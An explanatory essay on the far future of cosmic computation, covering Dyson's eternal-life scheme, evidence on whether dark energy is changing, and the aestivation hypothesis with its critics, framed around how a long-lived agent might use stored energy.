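If the society that Dyson imagined awake at 10⁻²¹ K used a constant 5 × 10⁻³⁵ watts, his budget of 6 × 10³⁰ joules would last about 4 × 10⁵⁷ years, provided nothing else went wrong. In Dyson's scheme, one finite store is enough to last forever, so a second adds nothing essential. But if power cannot fall below a minimum, each additional joule adds as much time as the one before, so an agent that wants to last as long as possible always has a reason to gather more.

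Extra matter is useful for more than its energy. More particles allow more reliable clocks, and a larger system has more states to pass through before it reaches the lowest one.

None of this is urgent. Krauss and Starkman estimated that the energy available in an expanding universe could support beings with a metabolism like ours for more than 10⁵⁰ years. A rough check gives a similar figure. Converting all the ordinary matter in the observable universe, some 10⁵³ kilograms, into energy would release about 10⁷⁰ joules, enough to run ten billion human bodies at 200 watts each for about 10⁵⁰ years. The deaths of stars, and perhaps the decay of protons, would cause problems long before then. For this reason, Krauss and Starkman described their limits as perhaps of more philosophical than practical interest.

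They also left open some possible ways out. Consciousness might not be a form of computation, though they found it hard to imagine a physical basis for it that escaped their conclusions. Strong gravity might make it possible to create a "baby universe", a new region of space that branches off from ours, and to send information or even life into it. Freese and Kinney add that an agent might bring in energy from far away through wormholes, or that the universe might contract and start again, though they note that life after such a restart might remember nothing from before it. Nobody knows how to do any of this, so an agent could not responsibly plan on it.

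### Can an agent outgrow its energy gap?

After two years of arguing with Krauss and Starkman, Dyson concluded that both sides could be right because they made different assumptions about life. Digital life stores information in separate states, as a computer chip does. Analog life stores it in continuously varying quantities, as a vinyl record does in the shape of its groove. Dyson conceded that digital life cannot last forever, because the energy gaps between its states stay the same size as the temperature falls, and eventually it has too little thermal energy to cross them.

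His candidate for analog life was Hoyle's fictional cloud of dust grains, which interact through electric and magnetic forces. Each grain would freeze into its own ground state, but the cloud could go on processing information in the positions and motions of the grains. As it cooled, it would expand. The typical energy of a grain's motion falls in inverse proportion to the cloud's size R, so its momentum falls as R^(−1/2). The number of quantum states open to each grain is proportional to the available volume times the cube of the momentum, which gives

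R³ × R^(−3/2) = R^(3/2).

A cloud that becomes 100 times wider therefore gives each grain 1,000 times as many states, or about ten more bits of memory. The number of states has no upper limit if the cloud can keep growing, so there is no fixed gap at which everything stops. Dyson also mentioned a theorem by the mathematicians Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards that an idealized analog device can measure numbers no digital computer can calculate. He acknowledged that the theorem does not prove analog life would last longer in the cold.

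The cloud gets around the energy gap, but it would still need a reliable way to wake itself. It would also fail if dark energy is constant, because it could not cool below the de Sitter temperature or expand forever. Gravity can hold a cloud with the mass of the Sun together only out to about 300 light-years, beyond which the accelerating expansion pulls the grains apart. Dyson's answer also does not help an agent that consists of software on ordinary chips, unless it can turn itself into something like the cloud and still count as the same agent. Dyson said that nobody yet knew whether human brains are digital, analog or a mixture.

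Freese and Kinney accept that life must end if dark energy is constant. Their reply to the argument about ground states applies only if dark energy weakens. The size of the horizon sets the longest wavelength that can behave as a quantum state, and so the lowest energy available. If dark energy is constant, the horizon stays the same size and this minimum energy is fixed. If dark energy weakens, the horizon grows and the minimum keeps falling, so a system could keep giving off heat without ever reaching a ground state.

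They called this argument speculative and were unsure whether such a system still counts as finite. That doubt matters because a memory chip of fixed size keeps the same energy gap however large the horizon becomes. To use the new states, an agent would have to spread out, much as Dyson's cloud does.

Freese and Kinney also checked whether quantum computers would change the answer. On the most optimistic assumption, a quantum machine could do the work of Q bits with only log₂ Q bits, which would reduce Dyson's 10³³ bits for humanity to about 110. An agent could then live far longer on the same fuel, but it would still need infinite energy to survive forever, because the saving only divides the energy it needs by a fixed number.

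They also conceded that, as long as the expansion accelerates, an agent cannot keep adding new material, so it can hold only a finite number of memories even if it can think forever. They concluded that life might be immortal even though every individual was mortal. An agent that wants only to continue might accept losing old memories, but one that identifies survival with keeping them could not.

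### Is dark energy constant?

Both replies depend on dark energy weakening, and since 2024 some measurements have suggested that it does. The most important come from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) in Arizona, which is mapping almost 50 million galaxies. Sound waves in the hot early universe made galaxies slightly more likely to form at a particular distance from each other, and the expansion of the universe has since stretched that distance to nearly 500 million light-years. Astronomers use it as a ruler. They compare how large it appears at different distances from us, and so at different times in the past, to work out how fast the universe was expanding. *DESI DR2 Results II* (2025) reports measurements from the first three years of data that are 30 to 50 percent more precise than those from the first release.

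To test for change, researchers usually describe dark energy's pressure-to-density ratio w with the formula

w = w₀ + w_a(1 − a),

where a is the size of the universe relative to today. Constant dark energy has w₀ = −1 and w_a = 0. The DESI team combined its map with the cosmic microwave background and with supernovae, exploding stars whose known brightness reveals their distance. The result favoured a changing w, with a strength that depended on the collection of supernovae.

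The strength of the evidence that dark energy is changing is given in standard deviations (σ). If dark energy were constant, chance would produce a 3σ result about once in 370 tries and a 5σ result about once in 1.7 million. Physicists normally ask for 5σ before they announce a discovery. Camilleri, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Supernovae Unite*, report that DESI's first data release already favoured changing dark energy at about 2.5σ to 3.9σ. They also list the results of the second release, in 2025, and report how later corrections changed them.

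| Supernovae combined with DESI and the microwave background | 2025 | After corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Pantheon+ | 2.8σ | 3.2σ |
| Union3 | 3.8σ | 3.4σ |
| Dark Energy Survey, five years | 4.2σ | 3.2σ |
| Pantheon+ and Dark Energy Survey merged | none | 3.3σ |

The corrections brought the three collections into better agreement, which makes it less likely that a fault in one of them created the whole effect. They also removed the most impressive number. The last row is Camilleri and colleagues' own analysis of 2,884 supernovae, the largest such collection so far. Their Bayesian comparison, which tests whether the better fit justifies the formula's two extra adjustable numbers, only weakly favored dark energy that changes over time.

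Other recent analyses find a similar or slightly weaker effect. Adame, Aguilar and colleagues (2026), in *DESI DR2 Results IV*, used the light of distant quasars, very bright galactic centres, to measure the expansion when the universe was less than a third of its present size. They found a 2.7σ preference for changing dark energy without supernovae and 3.2σ with them, so the supernovae are not the only source of the signal. *SPT-3G D1* (2026), which includes new data from the South Pole Telescope, finds a preference of less than 3σ with two of the three supernova collections.

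Surveys that measure how gravity distorts the images of galaxies also suggest that dark energy changes over time. *Probing Dynamical Dark Energy with Hyper Suprime-Cam Year 3 Cosmic Shear* (2026) finds that two such surveys agree on a w that is above −1 today and was lower in the past. Their agreement is weaker support because both results also rely on supernovae and one includes DESI's measurements. Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026) reports that the final results of the Dark Energy Survey do not quite fit the standard theory either.

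The main criticism is that the signal appears most clearly when researchers combine very different kinds of data, so a small error in one can look like a change in dark energy. For example, according to Camilleri and colleagues, the correction to the Dark Energy Survey moved the result from supernovae alone by less than 0.2σ but lowered the combined result by about 1σ. Critics, including the cosmologist George Efstathiou, also pointed to a mismatch in brightness between near and distant supernovae that appear in two of the collections. Members of the survey replied that better modelling explains most of the mismatch, and that the critics had not allowed for the faint supernovae each survey misses.

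If dark energy is constant, DESI's results also disagree mildly with the microwave background, by 2.2σ according to Adame and colleagues. The disagreement would disappear if dark energy changes over time, but an undiscovered error in either measurement might also explain it. Experts remain divided. In *Dark energy could be fading*, Schilling (2026) quotes the astrophysicist Catherine Heymans as "very convinced" by the DESI result. Efstathiou told Schilling that the team put the chance of a fluke at 1 in 50,000, and that he was even more confident that their interpretation was wrong.

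In 2025 a team at Yonsei University in Seoul reanalysed supernova data and suggested that the universe's expansion is no longer accelerating. Mapping Ignorance's *The universe is still accelerating* (2026) calls this a false alarm.

The evidence that dark energy is changing is at around 3σ, and several of the analyses share much of their data. This is strong enough to take the change seriously but not to rely on it. An agent planning for the far future would have to allow for both constant and changing dark energy.

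### If dark energy fades, or the expansion reverses

Fading dark energy could keep a survivor's store from running out only if the fading continued. The temperature of the horizon's radiation is proportional to the square root of dark energy's density. If the density fell to 1 percent of its present value and then stayed there, the lowest temperature would be a tenth of what it is with constant dark energy. Each erasure would need a tenth as much energy, so the same fuel would allow ten times as many. But the minimum energy per erasure would still be above zero, so the store would still run out.

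If dark energy's density fades towards zero, the temperature no longer has a minimum above zero. It could fall slowly. If w stays at −0.95, for example, the horizon's temperature would halve in about 190 billion years and halve again over the next 380 billion, which is still fast enough for Dyson's schedule. Freese and Kinney also studied fields whose energy V depends on the field's strength φ as V ∝ φⁿ, with n negative. The temperature then falls as a power of time equal to |n|/(4 + |n|). Dyson's total energy use is finite only if that power exceeds 1/3, which requires n below −2. With n = −4 the power is 1/2 and an endless life is possible, while with n = −1 it is 1/5 and the energy needed grows without limit.

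Even then, only part of Dyson's case holds. The agent still needs a clock that works through ever longer sleeps and a body that can spread out as it cools. Its memory also remains finite as long as the universe's expansion accelerates.

A reversal of the expansion would impose a hard deadline. In a flat universe, this would require dark energy to fall below zero. If it only faded to zero, the remaining matter would slow the expansion but never quite stop it. With negative dark energy, space would eventually contract towards a "Big Crunch", and the background radiation would heat up again. By the time distances had shrunk to a hundredth of their present size, the radiation would be at about 270 K, close to the freezing point of water, and still getting hotter. An agent that depends on cold surroundings would lose them well before the end.

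More fuel would not postpone that date. An agent would need enough to reach it, and any extra might let it think faster but would not lengthen its life. A finite amount of fuel could therefore fully satisfy a goal of surviving for as many years as possible. Vaas (2006), in *Dark Energy and Life's Ultimate Future*, also lists a "Big Rip", which would set a deadline too if dark energy grew denser and eventually tore all structures apart. The recent measurements do not suggest a Big Rip, because they put w above −1 today, which means that the density is now falling.

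They do not point clearly towards any other ending either. Camilleri and colleagues found w₀ = −0.861 and w_a = −0.60. If these values are taken literally, the acceleration would end when the universe is about 1.8 times its present size, roughly ten billion years from now. After that, w would rise without limit in the formula, which it does for no known form of energy. Researchers chose the formula because it is a convenient description of the past, and it cannot serve as a forecast.

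To show that dark energy is changing, astronomers would need to find that w differs from −1 by at least 5σ, and the result would have to hold when any single dataset is removed. The European space telescope Euclid may provide the next major test. *Euclid First Data Release 1 (DR1)* (Aussel, 2026) describes a first catalogue of about a billion objects, published in November 2026. The measurements needed to study dark energy are due in June 2027.

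No measurement could prove that dark energy will stay constant forever. If w were fixed at −0.99, present surveys could not distinguish it from −1, yet the horizon's temperature would halve within a trillion years and keep falling. Even if a change in dark energy were confirmed, predicting whether its density will level off, fade to zero or turn negative would require a tested theory of what dark energy is. Later observers will also have less evidence. *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) notes that if humans had emerged much later, they might have found it hard to discover that the universe is expanding. An agent that wants to know which future to prepare for should therefore measure the expansion while it can still see other galaxies.

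## The case for gathering matter and waiting: the aestivation hypothesis

If dark energy is constant, a finite store of energy can power only a finite amount of computation. An agent can compute more with each joule at lower temperatures, and the sky will keep cooling for about a trillion years. Sandberg and colleagues concluded that a civilization should gather its matter early and leave it almost untouched until then. They called this aestivation, after the way some animals sleep through hot summers. They estimated that each joule could eventually power 10³⁰ times as much computation as it can today.

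An aestivating civilization sleeps once, at the start, because erasing information will take less energy later. In Dyson's hibernation, by contrast, a society sleeps repeatedly, for longer each time, because it cannot get rid of its heat fast enough.

### A goal that always benefits from more computation

Sandberg and colleagues assumed the open-ended goal of performing as many computations as possible. They argued that civilizations with almost any goal would want more computation, even if they did not value it for its own sake.

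Some theories of value hold that certain states of the world are good. If the good state is happiness, more resources can support more happy minds. If it is knowledge, more resources allow more processing and storage. Other theories place value in actions. An action that has any effect changes the state of the world, so it changes information too. In an interview that Wiblin and Harris (2018) published as *Where are the aliens?*, Sandberg applied this even to falling in love. He said that if no information changed, nobody could tell that it had happened.

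The paper also gives a reason for a civilization to gather more than its present goals require. Once it sends out colonists, it may never be able to renegotiate the plan with them, so if it is unsure that its values are right, it may want enough resources to serve other values as well.

Whether the aestivation argument applies to a survival-only agent depends on how the agent counts survival. Wiblin and Harris explain the appeal of computation by comparing twice as many computations to a life twice as long in subjective time. An agent that wants as many moments of experience as possible therefore has the kind of goal that Sandberg and colleagues assumed, but one that wants only to exist at every future date does not, because it gains nothing from computation beyond what its repairs require. Sandberg and colleagues acknowledged such cases in an endnote on "stay at home" civilizations, which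 have bounded goals that they could eventually satisfy with local matter. They thought these civilizations might be common, but warned that staying small is risky if others are expanding nearby.

As an answer to the Fermi question, the hypothesis needs six assumptions:

1. Some civilizations matured much earlier than humanity.
2. Such civilizations can expand over large volumes of space and control what is there.
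3. They have solved their internal coordination problems.
4. A civilization can keep control of its volume against others.
5. At least some mature civilizations choose to aestivate.
6. Aestivation is largely invisible.

Sandberg and colleagues thought early civilizations and wide expansion were likely. In earlier work, Armstrong and Sandberg had calculated that one solar system has enough resources to send colonizing machines to nearly every star in a sizeable part of the visible universe. If either assumption is false, that answers the Fermi question. Sandberg and colleagues found it harder to judge whether civilizations can coordinate and defend their territory.

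Only part of this list applies to an agent deciding what to do with its own matter. Such an agent can have good reason to wait even if no other civilization exists, or if the agent is visible to everyone. But it must be able to keep others away from its store and stop its own members from using it early. The case for waiting therefore does not depend on whether aliens are aestivating. According to Pocket, neither Sandberg nor Ćirković thinks it likely that they are, and Sandberg considers it more probable that aliens do not exist or are very far away.

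### Why a stored joule gains value

By Landauer's limit, a store of energy E can power at most

N = E / (kT ln 2)

bit erasures into surroundings at temperature T. Ćirković and Radujkov, in *On the Maximal Quantity of Processed Information in the Physical Eschatological Context*, worked this out for matter that an agent converts completely into energy. One solar mass allows about 7 × 10⁶⁹ erasures at the present temperature of the background radiation. At the de Sitter temperature, the same mass would allow about 7 × 10⁹⁹.

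The number of erasures a joule can power doubles each time the background temperature halves. About a hundred halvings are still to come, and together they multiply that number by about 10³⁰. Reversible computing reduces the number of erasures an agent needs but does not change how many a joule can power.

*Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (Bennett, Hanson and Riedel, 2019) summarizes the argument, and Sandberg confirmed that the summary is fair. According to the summary, the calculation uses energy because other kinds of order, such as aligned atomic spins, seem to make up only a small fraction of the negentropy found in nature. Bennett and colleagues dispute the next step, that an agent must push its entropy into the background radiation.

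Cold would also allow a larger memory, because each bit would need a lower energy barrier. Sandberg and colleagues considered 10⁴³ kilograms of matter spread through a supercluster, a group of galaxy clusters, with a radius of about 160 million light-years. At 3 K, this matter could store about 10⁶¹ bits. At the de Sitter temperature the theoretical limit is 10⁷⁵ bits, but each bit would have to be lighter than an electron. Allowing for the mass of real particles, they put the practical limit near 10⁶⁹ bits, a hundred million times the capacity at 3 K. Bits that heavy would rarely tunnel through their barriers, so there would be few errors.

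### How long to wait, and why to stop

To find the waiting time, start with the background's present temperature T₀ and let it fall exponentially:

T(t) = T₀e^(−Ht).

The wait ends when this equals the de Sitter temperature T_dS. Taking logarithms gives

t = ln(T₀/T_dS) / H.

The ratio of the two temperatures is about 10³⁰, and its natural logarithm is about 69. At today's expansion rate, 1/H is about 14.4 billion years, so the wait is 69 times that, or about a trillion years. As matter thins out, H will settle at roughly five sixths of its present value, lengthening the wait to about 1.2 trillion years.

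Sandberg and colleagues print this formula with H multiplying the logarithm instead of dividing it, which must be a slip because the result would be a rate, not a time. Their stated answer of 1.4 trillion years is the right size. Ćirković and Radujkov had earlier given the formula correctly and found 1.14 trillion years, using a slower expansion rate. In *The Evolution of the Cosmic Microwave Background*, Zibin, Moss and Scott (2007) found that the background will reach the de Sitter temperature when the universe is about a trillion years old.

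Zibin and colleagues calculated that the background now cools by only a millionth of a degree in 5,000 years. By the end of the wait, its typical wavelength will be about as long as the distance to the horizon. They also cite a calculation that the thin gas inside galaxies will block the stretched waves well before then. The same gas would stop an agent from radiating heat at those wavelengths, so an agent in a galaxy might have to clear the gas or leave the galaxy before it could release heat into the sky at its coldest.

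A trillion years is also a minimum. Some stars will still be shining then, keeping their surroundings much warmer than the background radiation. Ćirković and Radujkov expected other sources of radiation, such as evaporating black holes and perhaps decaying protons, to delay the final cold, probably by many orders of magnitude.

Some places may already be colder than the sky. Sandberg and colleagues mention in a footnote that a black hole of a billion solar masses is far colder than today's background radiation and will remain colder for another 520 billion years. Its temperature is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷ K. An agent that could use such a black hole as a heat sink would have less to gain from waiting for the sky to cool.

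The de Sitter temperature is the lowest the universe can reach, and this gives the agent a reason to stop waiting. If the energy needed for an erasure fell forever, the agent would always gain by saving its store a little longer, and if it always waited for that gain, it would never use any of the store. Economists call this the paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge. With a lowest temperature, waiting eventually gains nothing, while the agent's matter continues to decay. Sandberg described this moment to Wiblin and Harris as "a natural harvest time".

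The agent might reasonably stop waiting much earlier. In the supercluster-sized memory, heat causes most errors above about 10⁻⁸ K, and quantum tunnelling causes most below that. Further cooling would reduce the energy needed for each repair but would no longer make errors much rarer. Sandberg and colleagues calculated that the background will reach 10⁻⁸ K in about 270 billion years. A joule would then power about 300 million times as many erasures as today.

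An agent that started work at once, letting its efficiency improve as the universe cooled, would get almost nothing from the energy it used early. If it used a tenth of its store now and saved the rest for the cold, it would lose nearly a tenth of all the computation it could ever do. Most of the benefit of waiting comes near the end, because the last 14 billion years of cooling multiply the computation each unit of energy yields by as much as the first 14 billion. Even the full wait, though, is short compared with the age that matter may reach.

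### Why an agent should use its store slowly

An agent that starts work in the cold will warm itself up. All the power P that it uses eventually leaves as heat. A sphere of radius r that absorbs and emits radiation perfectly gives off 4πr²σT⁴ watts, where σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ in SI units. Its temperature settles where the heat it emits equals the power it uses. If the surroundings are much colder than the sphere, this gives

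T = (P / 4πσr²)^(1/4).

The complete formula of Sandberg and colleagues adds T_dS⁴ inside the brackets, so that the temperature never falls below that of the horizon's radiation.

Their example is a civilization the size of a supercluster that runs on a single watt. Its temperature would be 2.8 × 10⁻¹¹ K, and it could perform 3.8 × 10³³ erasures per second. Even at such low power, it would be about 10¹⁹ times as hot as the de Sitter temperature.

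If the civilization uses 16 times as much power, its temperature doubles, so it performs eight times as many erasures per second. But its energy store runs out 16 times sooner, so it achieves only half as many erasures in total. In general, the erasure rate grows as P^(3/4) while the total falls as P^(−1/4), so an agent that wants the largest total should use its energy as slowly as it can.

If a deadline such as proton decay limits the agent's time, it should spread its energy evenly over the time available. The total number of erasures then grows as the fourth root of that time, so an agent with 16 times as long can perform twice as many. If the deadline and the radiator are fixed, the total grows as the three-quarter power of the energy stored. Doubling that energy yields only 68 percent more erasures, because the extra power warms the agent. The goal is still open-ended, since more energy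 always helps, but the gain is less than proportional unless the agent also builds a larger radiator.

Working slowly has few other drawbacks in an empty universe. A mind that slows down along with its computer does not notice the change. Quantum mechanics limits the speed of a computation, but the energy in the machine's own matter allows very fast steps. The size of the civilization causes a more serious delay, because a signal would take 326 million years to cross it. If each step of a computation had to wait for a signal from the far side, the civilization could still complete about 10²⁵ steps before protons decayed at 10³⁴ years. A civilization of separate minds that did not need to consult one another could compute much more.

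The case for waiting applies to an agent that runs short of energy. One with plenty of energy but little time or matter would choose differently. *Slysh haloes* (2026), which proposes a search for the faint heat of cold computers, contrasts them with small, hot computers. The hot ones perform the most operations per second for each kilogram of hardware, while the cold ones perform the most operations per joule. Nobody can know in advance whether a real civilization would run short of hardware or of energy.

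### The supercluster example, recalculated

Sandberg and colleagues applied these formulas to the ordinary matter of a supercluster. In their first case, the civilization expects protons to decay after 10³³ years and uses up its matter at a steady rate before then. Its power is 5.7 × 10²¹ watts, about that of a dim red dwarf star, and its temperature is 7.6 × 10⁻⁶ K. The temperature follows from the formula, but their figure of 10⁸⁰ erasures does not.

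A power of 5.7 × 10²¹ watts for 10³³ years adds up to 1.8 × 10⁶² joules, which is the energy contained in about 10¹⁵ Suns. At 7.6 × 10⁻⁶ K, one erasure takes 7.3 × 10⁻²⁹ joules. Dividing the first number by the second gives

N ≈ 2.5 × 10⁹⁰ erasures.

This result is recalculated from the paper's formulas. The paper itself gives 10⁸⁰, both in the preprint and in the copy of the journal article in Sandberg and colleagues' university repository. That figure cannot be right, because the same store would allow 6 × 10⁸⁴ erasures at 3 K, so the civilization would have done 60,000 times better by not waiting.

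The paper's other cases support the higher figure. In one, the civilization runs at 10⁻⁸ K for 5.7 × 10⁴⁴ years and achieves 10⁹³ erasures. Shortening that run to 10³³ years divides the time by almost 10¹², so by the fourth-root rule the number of erasures should fall by a factor of less than a thousand, again to about 10⁹⁰.

The table shows the paper's three cases, with erasures and gains recalculated. Each gain is relative to spending the same store at 3 K.

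| Working temperature | Power | Time to use up the store | Erasures | Gain over 3 K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.6 × 10⁻⁶ K | 5.7 × 10²¹ W | 10³³ years | 2.5 × 10⁹⁰ | 4 × 10⁵ |
| 10⁻⁸ K | About 10¹⁰ W | About 5 × 10⁴⁴ years | 2 × 10⁹³ | 3 × 10⁸ |
| Near 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ K | About 10⁻⁷⁶ W | About 10¹³⁰ years | 7 × 10¹¹⁴ | 10³⁰ |

The full gain of 10³⁰ therefore requires running for about 10¹³⁰ years, far longer than the 10⁹⁸ years a black hole with the mass of a galaxy takes to evaporate. The civilization would perform one erasure roughly every 10¹⁶ years. If protons decay after 10³³ years, the gain is about 400,000. Experiments suggest that protons last longer, but a lifetime ten times as long would raise the gain only to about 700,000.

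A civilization with that deadline would also have no reason to wait a trillion years. Its own heat would keep it at or above 7.6 × 10⁻⁶ K, and the background will cool to that temperature in about 200 billion years.

Even these gains assume that the civilization absorbs and emits radiation across its whole surface, as the sphere in the formula does. If it spread its entire store over a sphere of that size, each square metre would contain less than a tenth of a gram.

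The smaller gain affects the paper's two most striking comparisons differently. Sandberg and colleagues wrote that using one supercluster late is worth more than colonizing the rest of the reachable universe and using it early. By their estimates, the stars that a civilization could reach at 99 percent of the speed of light have about 70,000 times the mass of the stars in a supercluster. A 400,000-fold gain from waiting is still larger than that, so the claim holds, but by a factor of about six instead of more than 10²⁵. Expanding early and then waiting would yield even more, which is why the hypothesis combines the two.

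They also wrote that the Earth's mass, used late, could power more computation than burning the whole observable universe today. That requires a gain of at least 10²⁸ in computation per joule. Suppose an agent converts the Earth's mass into energy evenly over 10³³ years and radiates the heat from a surface the size of the Earth's. It uses about 17 watts and runs at about 0.03 K. The gain over computing at 3 K is about a hundred, so the Earth's mass would power as much computation as a hundred Earth masses used today, or roughly a third of Jupiter's mass. With a radiator as wide as the Earth's orbit, the gain rises to about 17,000.

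Waiting still helps in every case above if the agent must send its waste heat into the background radiation. The benefit depends on how long matter lasts and how large a radiator the agent can build, and 10³⁰ is the limit when neither is a constraint. A survival-only agent that counts moments of experience can therefore use large amounts of matter both as fuel and as a surface for getting rid of heat.

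### Would a rational agent be so patient?

People usually value a benefit less if it comes later, and economists describe this with a discount rate. Even a tiny rate defeats the case for waiting. Suppose an agent values each erasure less by a fraction r for every year of delay. The value of a stored joule then changes as

e^((H − r)t),

so waiting pays only if r is smaller than H, which is about one part in 14 billion per year. At a discount rate of one part in a billion, far below any that a business or government uses, an agent should spend its store now.

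Sandberg and colleagues gave several reasons to expect discount rates near zero. One reason to discount a future benefit is that the agent may not live to enjoy it, but a mature civilization should already have removed most threats to itself. Projects such as interstellar travel and enormous feats of engineering take so long that perhaps only patient civilizations would attempt them. Sandberg and colleagues also cited the philosopher John Broome's argument that it makes sense to discount the price of goods but may not make sense to discount well-being itself.

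Their most distinctive reason for waiting is that a sleeper does not experience the delay. If a civilization can pause its minds, a trillion years pass for it in an instant, and it wakes able to do enormously more. Impatience measured in subjective time is therefore no reason to avoid waiting. The civilization would also miss little while it slept. Sandberg told Wiblin and Harris that after seeing a hundred elliptical galaxies and a hundred spiral ones, it would find few surprises left. He thought a young civilization should heal its sick, help its poor and explore before waiting like this.

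An agent that sleeps doesn't experience the wait, but its risk of being destroyed still accumulates every calendar year. Suppose that risk is one in 100 billion per year. Over a trillion years, the chance of surviving is about 1 in 22,000. An agent that wants to maximize its expected number of computations would accept those odds for a 10³⁰-fold gain. But if a survival-only agent could live out a long span of subjective time now, sleeping would mean giving that up for a 99.995 percent chance of never waking.

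Sandberg and colleagues answered that the sleeper's machinery could last if it kept backup copies, with the number of copies growing as the logarithm of time. Backups protect against accidents that strike copies independently, but not against common-mode risks, which could destroy every copy at once. To have a good chance of waking, the agent needs the annual probability of such a loss to be well below one in a trillion.

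In an online discussion of the paper by Sandberg and colleagues, one reader objected that the paper gives no special reason to expect near-zero interest rates everywhere, or indifference to danger and to errors in the theory. Another reader suggested that value probably grows much more slowly than the amount of computation, in which case an agent should care more about surviving at all than about gaining vastly more computation.

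For example, suppose an agent values every tenfold increase in its total erasures equally. The supercluster's gain before proton decay, from 6 × 10⁸⁴ to 2.5 × 10⁹⁰ erasures, then raises the value of the agent's future by less than 7 percent, so it should accept at most about a 6 percent risk of losing everything for that gain. An agent that values every erasure equally would accept a risk of more than 99.999 percent for the same gain.

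The argument for waiting is therefore strongest for agents that want as much as possible and will accept a low chance of getting it. A cautious agent should wait only if sleeping is nearly as safe as finishing its life early.

### If the universe has another ending

Sandberg and colleagues also considered what an agent should do if dark energy is not constant. The agent would have to use its energy before any Big Rip, but they expected that to be far enough away for waiting to make sense. Even if a Big Rip were only 100 billion years away, the temperature of the cosmic background would first fall by a factor of about a thousand. The agent would need to leave enough time to use its stored energy without overheating.

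If the horizon gave off no radiation, the temperature would have no minimum above zero. The paper's advice is then to wait until protons or black holes decay, or until the agent's own heat matters as much as the background radiation. The lack of a minimum would make almost no difference to a civilization the size of a supercluster with a deadline of 10³³ years, because its own heat would already keep it more than 10²⁴ times as hot as the de Sitter temperature.

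The wait would be longer if dark energy faded away and the universe expanded as it would with matter alone. The background would then cool more slowly, as t^(−2/3), and reach 7.6 × 10⁻⁶ K after about 3 × 10¹⁸ years instead of 200 billion. That is still a very small fraction of 10³³ years, so the civilization would lose little by waiting.

Waiting would help an agent much less in a universe that eventually contracts. If space grew to ten times its present size and then began to shrink, the background radiation would never fall below about 0.27 K, so waiting could increase the computation possible per joule at most tenfold. The best time to use the stored energy would be around the turning point, because the background would warm again afterward.

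## The case that waiting gains nothing

The case for aestivation assumes that an agent must conserve energy, which does erase more bits per joule under a colder sky. Bennett and colleagues replied that an agent uses up order, or negentropy, when it works, while energy never disappears. Their central claim is that one bit of negentropy erases one bit of error at any time, whatever the temperature of the background radiation. If so, an agent can be active now and lose nothing later, provided that it contains its waste heat instead of releasing it into the sky.

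Charles Bennett is a physicist and a founder of the theory of reversible computing, Robin Hanson is an economist, and Jess Riedel is a quantum-information physicist. Hanson had held this view for two decades. In 1997 he wrote on a mailing list that erasing a bit takes one bit of entropy at any temperature. Dai (1997), in *Re: the ultimate refrigerator*, answered that an agent with free energy F can draw at most F/T of negentropy from a large source at temperature T, so the same free energy yields more negentropy at lower temperatures. The two statements are compatible, because one bit of negentropy always erases one bit, but the amount of negentropy a joule of fuel yields depends on where the heat goes. The aestivation dispute is over whether the heat has to go into the sky.

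### A model in which waiting pays

Sandberg and colleagues had argued informally, so Bennett and colleagues first built a model that reproduces their result. It has four parts:

- a memory tape that starts as all zeros and slowly fills with random bits, as the agent swaps its errors onto it
- a work source, which can supply a great deal of energy but has almost no room for entropy
- a heat bath, which stands for the background radiation and cools on a fixed schedule
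- an eraser, a machine that uses work to move entropy from the tape into the bath

Suppose the tape holds N random bits. If the work source and the eraser can't absorb the bits' entropy, it has to go into the bath. By Landauer's limit, the work source must then supply at least NkT ln 2 of energy, where T is the bath's temperature. A source that could clear the tape once with the bath at 3 K could clear it 100 times at 0.03 K, so the agent should wait.

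The work source in the model is unusual because it supplies energy but cannot absorb entropy, much like a raised weight that does work as it is lowered. Bennett and colleagues deny that an agent would have only energy stores of this kind. They think Sandberg and colleagues treated all the energy in a store as free energy, and so overlooked how much entropy the store could absorb.

### Putting the entropy somewhere else

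Today's universe is full of matter that is far from its maximum entropy. If a store has entropy S, and the most it could have with the same energy is S_max, then it can power

N = (S_max − S) / (k ln 2)

erasures without any help from the sky. This is the store's negentropy in bits.

An engine running between a kilogram of water at 350 K and another at 290 K can power an eraser that releases its waste heat into the cooler water. No energy leaves, so both kilograms end up at 320 K, as if someone had mixed them. If the engine and eraser are perfect, they erase about 4 × 10²⁴ bits before the temperatures equalize, whereas mixing erases none. This number doesn't depend on the temperature of the sky, so it is the same today as it would be in a trillion years.

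The water also still holds all its energy as heat, which the agent can use later, when the sky is colder. The agent has used up only the temperature difference between the two kilograms, which is all the erasures needed.

A later paper, *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales* (Gurses, 2026), adopts this way of counting. In its account, the rate at which a civilization can dispose of entropy limits the rate at which it can reset random bits. The entropy can go into a stock of low-entropy matter as well as a heat sink or a store of some other conserved quantity, such as spin.

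### Why the sky still looks like a reason to wait

Once the water is all at 320 K, the only remaining difference is between the water and the sky. Bennett and colleagues calculated how many bits an agent can erase by exploiting such a difference. Let a reservoir start at temperature T_R and have a constant heat capacity C, the heat it gives up for each degree it cools. An ideal engine working against a bath at temperature T turns a fraction 1 − T/T_R of that heat into work, and the fraction shrinks as the reservoir cools. Adding up the work until the two temperatures are equal, and dividing by kT ln 2, gives

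N = (C / k ln 2) × (b − 1 − ln b),

where b is the starting temperature of the reservoir divided by that of the bath.

For a reservoir at 300 K and a sky at 3 K, b is 100 and the bracket is about 94. Once the sky has cooled to 0.03 K, in some 70 to 80 billion years, b is 10,000 and the bracket is about 9,990. A reservoir with a heat capacity of one joule per degree therefore allows about 10²⁵ erasures in the first case and 10²⁷ in the second.

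A greedy user, who exploits every temperature difference as soon as it appears, gets only the 94. The first round cools the reservoir to 3 K and sends nearly all its heat into the sky. Each time the sky then cools a little, the reservoir is slightly warmer than the sky, and the user runs the engine again. For a small difference, the bracket is roughly half the square of the fractional drop in temperature. Halving each drop therefore doubles the number of rounds but divides the yield of each by four, which halves the total. If the user follows the sky from 3 K down to 0.03 K in ten equal-ratio steps, the steps add about 1.2 to the bracket in total. A hundred steps add about 0.1, and a user who keeps pace continuously adds nothing to the original 94.

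| How the agent uses a 300 K reservoir | Total of the brackets |
|---|---|
| Works at once at 3 K, then keeps pace with the cooling sky | 94 |
| Works at once at 3 K, then once more at 0.03 K | 189 |
| Waits and works only once, at 0.03 K | 9,990 |

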